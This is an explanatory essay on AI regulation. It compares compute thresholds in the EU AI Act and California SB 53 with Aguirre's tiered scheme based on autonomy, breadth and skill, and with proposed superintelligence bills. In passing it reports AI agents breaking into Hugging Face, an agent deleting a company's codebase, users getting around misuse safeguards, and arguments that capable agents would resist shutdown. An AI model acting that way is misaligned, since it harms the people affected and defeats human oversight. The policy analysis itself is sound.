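# Regulating AI by combinations of capabilities instead of a single threshold

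## Why a rule might name several capabilities instead of one number

Governments that regulate advanced AI have to decide which models their strictest rules cover. The European Union and California decide this mainly by the amount of computation used to train the model. This is a single-threshold rule, which applies when one measured quantity passes a set value. A rule can instead describe what an AI system can do. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), for example, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes keeping the strictest duties for systems that are highly autonomous, broad and skilled all at once, with lighter rules for the rest. This is a combination rule, which applies only when a system has several listed properties at the same time. AI law has little experience with such rules, but arms and export control has used them for decades.

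### Training compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training means running data through the model and adjusting the weights repeatedly until the model performs well. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European threshold is 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and the Californian threshold is ten times higher.

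*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate the number of operations used to train a model. The first is based on the hardware. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for thirty days, perform about 10^25 operations. The second is based on the size of the model and its training data. A common approximation is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so training a model with 400 billion weights on 4.2 trillion tokens also takes about 10^25 operations. The study recommends that developers report both estimates, because a large gap between them may indicate a false declaration.

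### The European and Californian thresholds

The EU's AI Act puts some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act classifies a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to establish directly, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute has such capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model meets this threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

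These duties have applied since August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

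The threshold is in dispute. By mid-2025, France and Germany had pressed for a higher one, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change it without a new act of parliament. As of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

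California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. The legislation database AGORA reproduces its text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish a short transparency report when it releases one. A developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use. An earlier version set the revenue threshold at $100 million to spare smaller startups, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The heavier duties therefore already depend on several conditions at once, but none measures how skilled or autonomous the model is.

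SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California recommended future legislation that would go further than SB 53, with state-set safety standards for all AI companies, mandatory independent testing, an emergency shutdown power and authority to cap AI that designs its own successors (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In a December 2025 order, the president told the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026).

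### Why lawmakers chose compute

The main attraction of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate training compute while still planning the model, whereas testing a model's skill has to wait until the model exists. Erben and colleagues give three further reasons for using compute. More compute has reliably produced more capable models. Outsiders such as cloud providers could in principle check the figure without seeing trade secrets. And compute costs money, so a high threshold puts the burden on companies that can afford it.

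California wrote similar preferences into SB 53. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider how early a developer can know that the law applies, how simple the determination is, and whether others can verify it. A definition based on autonomy, breadth and skill starts at a disadvantage to a compute threshold on all three. The case for it has to rest on accuracy, where compute thresholds have become weaker.

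### Why compute is a weak proxy

The oldest problem with a fixed compute threshold is that algorithms improve. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a model below the threshold can come to match one that was once far above it. The largest developers also keep spending more on computation. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the compute used to train the most advanced models grows ten-fold in about a year and a half, and a threshold that once covered only those models soon covers many ordinary ones. These two trends are reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 floating-point operations because the current one would cover older models that probably pose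 no systemic risk, but they also note that algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it.

A second difficulty is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model acquires much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost, so regulators have to decide whether to count the large model's compute towards the small model's total. Erben and colleagues offer accounting rules for this and similar techniques, but warn that every such rule gives developers a reason to favour designs that comply on paper.

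A model's capability can also depend on the computation it uses after training. Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 was an early example, work through a problem at length before answering. Letting such a model work longer can improve its answers without increasing its training compute. Erben and colleagues conclude that capability is now less closely linked to compute in the main training phase, though they still consider training compute the best measure available before deployment.

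How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. Erben and colleagues think it works best for finding the ten or twenty most advanced models, so that regulators can anticipate new capabilities. It works much less well for finding every model with a given dangerous ability. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate in the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research that models with freely downloadable weights are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. An ability that only a few closely watched models have today may therefore be available to anyone within a year, when a regulator who follows only the leading models will be watching newer ones.

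Training compute also measures the wrong thing for some risks. It is a property of the model (the trained network), but much of the danger depends on the system, which includes the model and its tools, software and permissions. A model has the same training compute whether it answers questions in a chat window or runs unattended with a route to the internet. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued in November, alleging that OpenAI had failed to secure its testing environments. The suit relies mainly on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance law, as Rubio-Licht explains in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026).

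### Three properties and eight kinds of system

The properties in the proposed combination rule are meant to describe such differences directly. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long or complex tasks without significant human direction. A robot vacuum cleaner has some autonomy because it can clean a flat while the owner is out. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do, including tasks it was not trained for. A chatbot that drafts a letter, explains a recipe and translates a menu is broad, even if it does none of these especially well. Skill is how well a system performs its tasks compared with human experts. A chess program on a phone is extremely skilled at chess but can't do anything else.

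If each of the three properties is either present or absent, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of system. The examples below are only illustrations.

| Autonomy | Breadth | Skill | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | A basic spelling checker |
| yes | no | no | A robot vacuum cleaner |
| no | yes | no | A small chatbot with mediocre answers on any subject |
| no | no | yes | A chess program |
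| yes | yes | no | An agent that takes on any office errand unattended and often botches it |
| yes | no | yes | A self-driving taxi |
| no | yes | yes | A chatbot that answers at expert level and acts only when asked |
| yes | yes | yes | An agent that works for days on unfamiliar projects and matches experts |

The combination rule covers only the last row. An any-one rule, which applies when a system has at least one property on the list, would cover seven of the eight rows, and a rule requiring any two would cover four. Adding a property to a combination rule can only shrink the group of systems it covers.

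All three properties in the table come in degrees, so someone has to decide how many hours of unattended work make a system autonomous, and how close to an expert is close enough. A combination rule therefore still needs a threshold for each property, and these properties are harder to measure than compute. Developers may also be tempted to stop just short of each threshold. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, critics already fear that companies might respond to SB 53 by keeping their models slightly below 10^26 operations or arranging their business to stay under the revenue line.

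### The two errors

A rule of this kind can cover harmless systems, which wastes the regulator's time and burdens developers needlessly, or it can miss dangerous ones. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. With a single threshold, the regulator can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other, because raising the threshold exempts dangerous models along with harmless ones.

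A combination rule is meant to avoid this trade-off by using more information. It exempts the chess program and the self-driving taxi, however skilled they become. But because it requires every property at once, it can easily miss systems it should cover. Suppose that regulators test for each property separately, that each test is right nine times in ten, and that the errors are independent. A system with all three properties then tests positive for all of them with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, so the rule misses more than a quarter of the systems it was written for. With the same tests, a rule that required only one of the properties would wrongly cover 27 percent of systems that have none. Deliberate evasion would make the combination rule miss even more systems, because a developer needs a low result on only one test and can choose the easiest.

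Even perfect tests could miss some dangerous systems, because those systems may lack one of the properties. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with making biological or chemical weapons. A chatbot can give such help without any autonomy if the person asking does the rest. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models already surpass PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse, and that users can consistently get around the safeguards. Aguirre's scheme would still place proportionate oversight on systems outside the strictest tier, so public safety from a risk like this would depend on how good those lighter rules are.

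### How export control works

Export control has the longest record of rules that join several technical conditions. A government publishes a control list of sensitive goods and technologies. Each entry describes an item, often by parameters such as a missile's range or a processor's speed, and the drafters can link the parameters with "and" or "or". An exporter whose product matches an entry generally needs a licence before shipping it to the countries the control covers. Officials then consider the buyer, the destination and the intended use. For some items and destinations they apply a presumption of denial, refusing the licence unless the applicant makes a strong case for an exception. A product that falls just short of the parameters can usually ship without a licence, unless the exporter knows that the buyer intends a prohibited use. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason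 to design such products, as makers of computer chips have done.

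## The proposal to restrict AI that is autonomous, broad and skilled at once

Aguirre proposes that regulators check whether an AI system is strong in autonomy, breadth and skill, much as export officials check a product against a list of technical parameters. The developer's duties would increase with the number of these capabilities in which the system is strong. He calls breadth "generality" and skill "intelligence", so the initials spell AGI, the usual abbreviation for artificial general intelligence. His proposal combines this test with tiers of regulation, a liability regime and two hard caps on computation.

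### Why the overlap matters most

When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, only humans combined all three properties. He argues that this combination makes people so effective, and that a machine with all three could replace them entirely. He expects competition to speed up that replacement, because a company or army whose rivals let AI make faster and better decisions would have to do the same.

The overlap also makes a system hard to control. A chess program can make moves that nobody foresaw, but it only plays chess. A broad system is unpredictable even in the range of things it might do. If the system is passive, a person can look at an unexpected output and discard it. An autonomous system may act before anyone looks, and a highly skilled one may do things that its supervisors can't evaluate. Aguirre adds a common argument from AI safety research that a competent agent, whatever its goal, has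 reason to acquire resources and to keep people from shutting it down, because both help it reach the goal.

These arguments are about machines that displace people or escape their control, so they are weaker when the concern is deliberate misuse. Aguirre accepts that AI can do serious harm while remaining a controllable tool, which he compares to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

### What counts as "strong"

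In an appendix, Aguirre defines a strong level of each property and gives examples on both sides of the line.

| Property | Test for "strong" | Examples | Non-examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Performs many-step tasks or takes complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or can easily be made to | Self-driving vehicles, robots, financial trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
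| Breadth | Has a wide scope, performs tasks that its developers did not deliberately train it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving vehicles, image generators |
| Skill | Matches human experts at its best tasks and, if it is a general model, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

GPT-4 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, and o3 is one of the company's later reasoning models. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and MuZero, which plays games.

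The phrase "can easily be made to" is new in the essay. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that hosts the essay online, had published a forerunner of the scheme a month earlier, *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). That version's autonomy test covered only what a system could already do. A language model by itself only produces text, but a scaffold (software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and act in repeated steps) can turn it into an agent. Under the earlier wording, a developer could have released a model without a scaffold, called it passive and left customers to add one. The new wording closes that loophole, but regulators then have to judge what counts as easy.

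GPT-4 shows how hard that judgement can be. Programs such as AutoGPT put it in a scaffold in 2023, and Aguirre notes that wrappers can turn language models into agents. Yet he lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, which makes sense only if a system has to perform tasks fairly reliably to count as strongly autonomous. He calculates that a system that gets each step right 97 percent of the time completes a twenty-step task about half the time. At 90 percent a step, it would succeed about one time in eight. A regulator who tests for autonomy will therefore partly be testing for skill.

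MuZero mastered Go, chess, shogi and dozens of video games, and Aguirre counts it as broad. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that plays Go can't play chess. Whether MuZero is broad, and therefore which tier it belongs in, depends on whether the regulator looks at the learning method or the trained model.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes agents by four properties instead of Aguirre's three: autonomy, generality, goal complexity and efficacy, meaning how far an agent can affect its surroundings. It profiles each system, such as a Waymo self-driving car or the chatbot ChatGPT 3.5, instead of counting its strong properties. Two of the lower levels on its autonomy scale differ in whether a system can do a single automated task or a range of them, which Aguirre would treat as a difference in breadth. A legislature that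 adopted his three properties would have to draw the boundaries between them itself, because researchers haven't agreed on any.

### The five tiers

The first four tiers depend on how many strong properties a system has, and the last depends only on computation. In the two middle tiers and RT-3, much depends on a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptably low.

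| Tier | Trigger | Duties for training | Duties for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Strong in none | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depend on risk and use; may include a safety case that national authorities approve |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below authorised levels, plus independent audits |
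| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees such a limit on risk, plus required features such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | More than 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in operation | Ban until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same ban |

The scheme therefore mixes different kinds of rule. RT-1 imposes light duties on systems with any one of the three properties, and RT-4 uses a single threshold. Only RT-3 requires all three.

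Developers of systems with two strong properties would still have to meet many requirements. For example, a company that built a broad and expert but passive chatbot would have to register the model with its national authority and let independent auditors attack it, both from the outside and with access to its inner workings. It would also need approval for its safety case in every country where people can use the chatbot. California's SB 53 requires much less, since the largest developers can write their own safety plans and do not have to wait for approval. Systems with low skill can also be unsafe. In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, according to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research.

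The Future of Life Institute had proposed stricter duties in February. Every system with one strong property would have needed a safety audit by national authorities, and every RT-3 system would have needed a mathematical proof that it meets its specifications, including that it will never resist a shutdown. Aguirre instead makes the duties for RT-1 systems depend on risk and asks for a guaranteed limit on risk for RT-3 systems.

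Even so, RT-3 may amount to a ban for now. Among other things, it requires alignment with human values, and Aguirre writes that no method exists, even in theory, to make AI systems deeply and reliably value what people care about. The essay's campaign website, Keep the Future Human, also calls for a ban of this kind, saying such systems "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure".

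Aguirre's count gives each property the same weight, so a skilled autonomous machine and a skilled passive chatbot can share a tier. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a later tier scheme, gives autonomy more weight. Its autonomy scale has five levels, from systems that only respond to prompts to systems that can acquire resources, create further agents or change their own deployment. The top two levels push a system towards the third tier even if its capabilities alone would put it in the second, on the grounds that autonomy multiplies the damage from any single misuse or malfunction.

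### Strict liability and the ways out of it

Aguirre points out that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force. He wants something that works sooner than regulation, so he proposes changing who pays when an AI system causes harm.

Someone who sues over an accident normally has to prove that the defendant was at fault. Fault is hard to prove with AI, because even developers can't fully explain why a model did what it did, and several companies may have contributed to the product. Aguirre therefore proposes that the law treat creating and operating systems in the overlap as "abnormally dangerous", a category that already covers activities such as transporting explosives. Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove fault. It would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any of the responsible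 companies and leave them to divide the cost. These rules would apply to the companies that create or host a model, not to its users. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Courts could also order a company to stop activities that endanger the public.

Developers could avoid strict liability through a safe harbour, a condition that frees whoever meets it from a stricter legal duty. Meeting any one of these conditions would return a developer to ordinary fault-based liability:

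- The system is weak, meaning roughly that it performs below expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited range of tasks.
- It is passive, meaning that even after modest modification it can do very little without direct human involvement and control.
- Its developer trained it and runs it with little compute, at most a tenth of what the caps allow.
- It is guaranteed to be safe, secure and controllable, through either mathematical proof or an analysis showing negligible expected harm.

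Credible estimates are enough for the compute condition. For the other conditions, the developer must prepare a safety case and get it approved by an agency or an auditor it has accredited. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the system best.

"Passive" is a stricter standard than falling short of strong autonomy, so a model could be too active for the safe harbour but not autonomous enough for RT-3. The proposal leaves open which kind of liability would apply to such a model.

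The compute condition creates a larger gap. If legislators set it at a tenth of the cap, a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP could escape strict liability even if it was highly autonomous, broad and skilled. Better algorithms make such models more likely every year. Aguirre does close the distillation loophole, by counting the large model's compute towards the total for the small model distilled from it.

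Liability also deters less as the possible harm grows, because a company can't pay damages greater than its assets. Aguirre concedes that liability is ultimately the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks to the public. Once regulators have written rules, complying with them could become the safe harbour.

### Why there are also caps on compute

Aguirre separates what governments should manage from what they should prohibit. He thinks strong institutions can manage powerful general systems despite the grey areas, but a prohibition needs a clear line that rival countries can verify. He most wants to prohibit superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans in all fields, and he considers definitions based on capability too contestable for that purpose. Inspectors can measure compute, although it is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

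The training cap of 10^27 FLOP is a hundred times the EU's threshold and was more than any developer had used when Aguirre wrote. The operating cap of 10^20 FLOP per second limits speed, because he worries that people can't supervise a system that works much faster than they do, just as a chief executive couldn't keep up with staff who all worked at a hundred times her pace. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs only 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to process text as fast as people do, but reasoning takes far more. He estimates that o3 spent 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a test where people take ten to a hundred seconds per puzzle. Matching their pace would take about 10^20 FLOP per second, which is the cap.

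Only a handful of companies make the most advanced AI chips, and those chips can carry security features like the ones that lock a stolen phone. A regulator could license each chip for a limited number of operations, after which the chip would stop working until the regulator renewed the license. Aguirre suggests requiring regularly renewed permission for any cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, which in early 2025 meant about a thousand Nvidia H100 chips.

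Aguirre acknowledges that the caps may not last. According to a study he cites, the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most advanced models, a capability that took 10^27 FLOP in March 2025 would take a tenth of that by late 2027. Developers are also getting closer to the cap by using more computation. At the growth rate Erben and colleagues reported, a developer that used 10^26 FLOP in March 2025 would have reached 10^27 by about September 2026. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the caps as algorithms improve, but lower caps would bring more ordinary hardware under control. He already expects objections about privacy and surveillance.

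The tier table bans any model that "also" exceeds a cap, which could mean only models already in RT-3, but the essay's main text applies the caps to all AI models. The difference would matter in a statute, because the broader reading would ban a very large weather model with no autonomy and no breadth.

### Four systems in the tiers

AlphaFold is the easiest case. It predicts protein structures better than any human but can't do anything else and doesn't act on its own. The Future of Life Institute places it in the tier for one strong property, and Aguirre's definitions give the same result. Its developer would have no duties during training and could claim several of the safe harbours.

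A self-driving car is highly autonomous but narrow. Aguirre would keep the considerable regulation that already applies to such cars and exempt their makers from the enhanced liability. A car that drives worse than an expert human would fall in RT-1, and one that matches an expert would fall in RT-2, where the maker must register the system, submit to audits and obtain approval for a safety case. Improving the car's driving could therefore increase the maker's duties. The Singapore Consensus, by contrast, describes the risk of losing control of a car that outperforms every human driver as negligible, because the car is narrow.

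GPT-4 is broad but, by Aguirre's definitions, neither strongly autonomous nor strongly skilled, so it falls in RT-1. Its training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. An advantage of capability tiers over a compute threshold is that an older model like this would have light duties without anyone having to raise the threshold. Its developer would still have to report its compute, because Aguirre sets the reporting threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

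The fourth case is a leading public AI agent of late 2026. Such agents meet the test for autonomy because they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and users can let them operate a browser or a whole computer. Aguirre counts GPT-4 as broad and o3 as skilled, and the leading agents of late 2026 surpass both, so they almost certainly have the other two properties as well and belong in RT-3.

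Aguirre listed o3 as strong even though its skill was uneven. He thought that, with tools and a scaffold, it might match experts "at least for mathematics, programming, and some hard sciences". A developer might nonetheless object that the agents' skill is uneven, because the test for a general model requires expert performance across a broad range of tasks, and the Singapore Consensus reports consistent gaps between agents' benchmark results and the tasks they can reliably do in practice. Asking for approval before important steps doesn't show that an agent lacks autonomy if the user can turn the approvals off.

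### A preventive rule that arrives late

Aguirre uses "full AGI" to mean a system that can autonomously do roughly all human intellectual work at or above the level of top experts, which no single person can do. This bar is much higher than the one for RT-3, and in March 2025 he knew of no system that met it. A system can therefore be highly autonomous, broad and skilled without being full AGI, which is what he most wants to prevent.

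Still, a law based on his tiers would now apply from the start to products that many people already use. Regulators can't approve a training plan in advance for a model that already exists. They could demand a safety case for continued sale, but the Singapore Consensus finds that current verification techniques can't give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems will behave. If no developer can offer the required guarantee, regulators would have to take the leading agents off the market, exempt them, or set the bar for "strong" so high that the agents no longer count. The last option would leave prevention mostly to the compute caps. Aguirre anticipated this difficulty, warning that a system is exceedingly hard to roll back once companies have deployed it, especially after its level of capability has spread.

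The liability rules would be easier to introduce late. Strict liability for future harm does not depend on when the developer trained the model, and providers would have a reason to limit what their existing agents can do.

### The virology exception

In a footnote, Aguirre makes an exception to his scheme for an expert AI system in virology, which "should probably go in a higher tier" even if it is narrow and passive.

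Such a system would be classified with AlphaFold if only the properties were counted, because both are skilled, narrow and passive and so belong in RT-1. They differ in what they know, which matters because a malicious user can supply everything else. The exception implies that some grave risks don't depend on a combination of properties, and that regulators also need a list of dangerous subjects. As Aguirre notes, the 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, took a partly similar approach to biological capabilities.

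The compute caps would not help here. By his figures, AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, or roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP. A virology system trained with that much compute would use one five-millionth of what the training cap allows.

Aguirre doesn't specify how much higher the tier should be, and he applies the exception only to regulation. Under his liability rules, the developer could still claim the safe harbours for narrow and for passive systems. Elsewhere he calls for strong restrictions on the public release of powerful AI systems, like those on details of nuclear and explosive technology. These restrictions might keep a virology system from spreading, but they wouldn't change its tier.

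*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* includes subject area in its classification. It places systems for biological design, critical infrastructure, defence, aviation and some other fields in a higher tier than general-purpose systems of equal capability. This covers the virology expert without a special exception. However, a general-purpose chatbot with the same knowledge of viruses could rank lower on this measure, even though a malicious user could ask it the same questions.

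### The three properties as a research agenda

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reproduces the essay's diagram of three overlapping circles and describes systems with all three traits as the most difficult to align or control. This is some evidence that researchers find the diagram useful, but not that they reached the same idea independently. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute sat on the Consensus's steering committee, and Aguirre thanks him for comments on the essay.

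The contributors use the diagram to organise technical research and say they are not writing policy. To limit autonomy, they suggest work on sandboxing, which confines an agent so that it can affect only part of its environment. To limit breadth, they suggest "machine unlearning", which suppresses a model's abilities in dangerous fields. To limit skill, they suggest matching a system's ability to the difficulty and danger of the task, since many everyday requests don't need the most capable model.

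These methods reduce risk without necessarily changing a system's tier. A model that has unlearned virology can still write software and summarise contracts, so it remains broad. Unlearning does address the danger behind Aguirre's exception, but the technique is still fragile. According to the Singapore Consensus, even the best tamper-resistant methods withstand only several hundred steps of retraining aimed at restoring the lost abilities.

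## How lawmakers write definitions with several conditions

A word like "strong" can be a little vague in an essay, but a court has to be able to decide from a statute whether a particular product meets the definition. That decision often depends on how the drafters joined the conditions.

### Four ways to join conditions

Suppose a regulator scores AI systems from 0 to 10 on autonomy, breadth and skill, and counts 7 or more as strong. An expert chatbot scores 2, 9 and 9. If the law joins the conditions with "and", it doesn't cover the chatbot because the autonomy score is too low, but if it uses "or", the breadth score alone is enough for the law to apply.

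Under a weighted score, a high result on one property can make up for a low result on another. With equal weights and a pass mark of 20, the rule just covers the chatbot, while a system that scores 6 on everything totals 18 and is not covered. If autonomy counts double and the pass mark rises to 24, the chatbot scores 22 and is no longer covered, while the other system scores 24 and is. Drafters can also combine a score with mandatory conditions. When the United Kingdom introduced its points-based visa for skilled workers in late 2020, an applicant needed 70 points. Fifty came from conditions that everyone had to meet, such as speaking English, and applicants could earn the other 20 in several ways.

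A legislature can also name the factors that matter and let an official weigh them. Because this sets no fixed threshold, developers can't design products to fall just below one, but honest developers also can't be sure in advance whether the rule covers their products.

### How a treaty defined the battle tank

NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 1990. It limited each alliance to 20,000 battle tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, so both sides had to agree on what counted as a tank.

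The definition first describes a tank as an armoured fighting vehicle with heavy firepower, mainly from a high-velocity gun that fires directly at its target. The vehicle must also be well protected, move well across country and not be meant mainly for carrying troops. The definition then adds physical tests, which require the vehicle to run on tracks, weigh at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, and carry a gun of at least 75 millimetres calibre that can traverse a full circle. Inspectors can check these by looking at the tracks, weighing the vehicle, measuring the gun and turning the turret. The definition also covers any new wheeled vehicle that meets the other conditions, so an army could not avoid the limit by replacing tracks with wheels.

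The physical tests for a battle tank were not enough by themselves. The American M109 howitzer passes them all, since it runs on tracks, weighs well over 16.5 tonnes and has a 155-millimetre gun in a turret that turns full circle. Only the description of a tank excludes it, because a howitzer mostly fires over the horizon at targets its crew can't see, so someone has to judge what a gun is mainly for.

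A separate protocol removed that judgement for existing equipment. It listed the types that counted as tanks, including the American M1, the German Leopard 2 and the Soviet T-72, and put the M109 under artillery. Inspectors could identify a vehicle by sight, and no government could argue that its T-72s were not tanks. The members could update the list without formally amending the treaty. The general definition still applied to future vehicles.

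The treaty also limited vehicles that narrowly missed its definition of a battle tank. The Soviet PT-76, an amphibious tank with a 76-millimetre gun, weighs about 14 tonnes, which is too light to meet that definition. But vehicles of at least 6 tonnes with a gun that size counted as "heavy armament combat vehicles", and each alliance could have only 1,500 of those. Aguirre's scheme similarly has tiers for AI systems that are strong in only one or two of its properties.

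The EU's AI Act already requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. A list of named AI systems would be harder to maintain than a list of tanks, because a T-72's gun and weight stay the same, whereas a developer can replace an AI product's model, add tools or remove a restriction without changing the product's name. A regulator would have to list particular versions, together with the software they run in.

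### Four AI texts

The closest counterpart to the tank definition in AI legislation is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the much stricter *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (S. 5493). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the nonprofit ControlAI drafted. It is a private members' bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

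Of the four texts, only the EU's AI Act is law. Its Annex XIII lists the factors the Commission must consider when deciding whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

| Text | How it joins conditions | Autonomy | Breadth | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | All of three conditions | Long, effective operation in open-ended environments | Most domains or tasks | Matches or exceeds humans |
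| S. 5493 | Either of two definitions, or any of six traits | No general test | Most domains or tasks, in one definition | Exceeds humans, or has a listed ability |
| UK bill | One outcome, or any of four listed skills | Exercises the skill "independently" | No test | Ability in the listed field |
| Annex XIII | Factors for the Commission to weigh | Level of autonomy | Number of tasks without extra training | Benchmarks and evaluations |

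### Three conditions that overlap

S. 2938 defines artificial superintelligence as AI that meets three conditions. The first is the ability to let software pursue "broad objectives" in "open-ended environments" for long periods, working "autonomously and effectively". "Effectively" requires skill, while "open-ended" and "broad" require breadth. The second is human-level performance across most domains or tasks, which also requires both. A self-driving taxi fails both conditions because it can only drive. These conditions overlap, whereas weight and calibre in the tank definition are separate facts.

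The remaining condition, on self-modification, is weaker than it looks. The AI need only let software "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent" human control. An agent that codes as well as today's leading agents could potentially rewrite the software it runs in, so this condition would exempt few systems that met the other two. The clause ends with "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity", and it is unclear whether this phrase only describes such systems or adds another condition that a regulator would have to prove.

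These ambiguities would do little harm, because no developer's duties depend on the definition. The bill attaches its duties to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, so companies would look to compute to know their obligations. Developers of these systems would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The three conditions would tell officials what to look for when they advise Congress on whether the tested systems might become superintelligent and propose responses, which could include nationalisation.

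The same bill would also count any one of seven events as a "loss-of-control scenario", including when an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". A customer-service chatbot that ignores its operator's instruction to keep answers short would arguably meet this condition.

### A ban on any one trait

The breadth of a definition matters much more in S. 5493, which carries prison sentences of up to 20 years. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill gives two definitions of superintelligence. A system meets the first if it outperforms human thinking across most domains or tasks, and the second if it could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment and carry it out. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, came out before the bill's text and referred to "a broad range"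 of domains, a lower bar than most domains. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules.

A further, broader ban in S. 5493 would stop anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Del Schlangen, writing in the magazine Reason in November 2026, quotes the bill's definition of such a characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is hacking. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Self-modification is enough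 by itself under S. 5493, but the other American bill, S. 2938, counts it only alongside long autonomous operation and human-level breadth.

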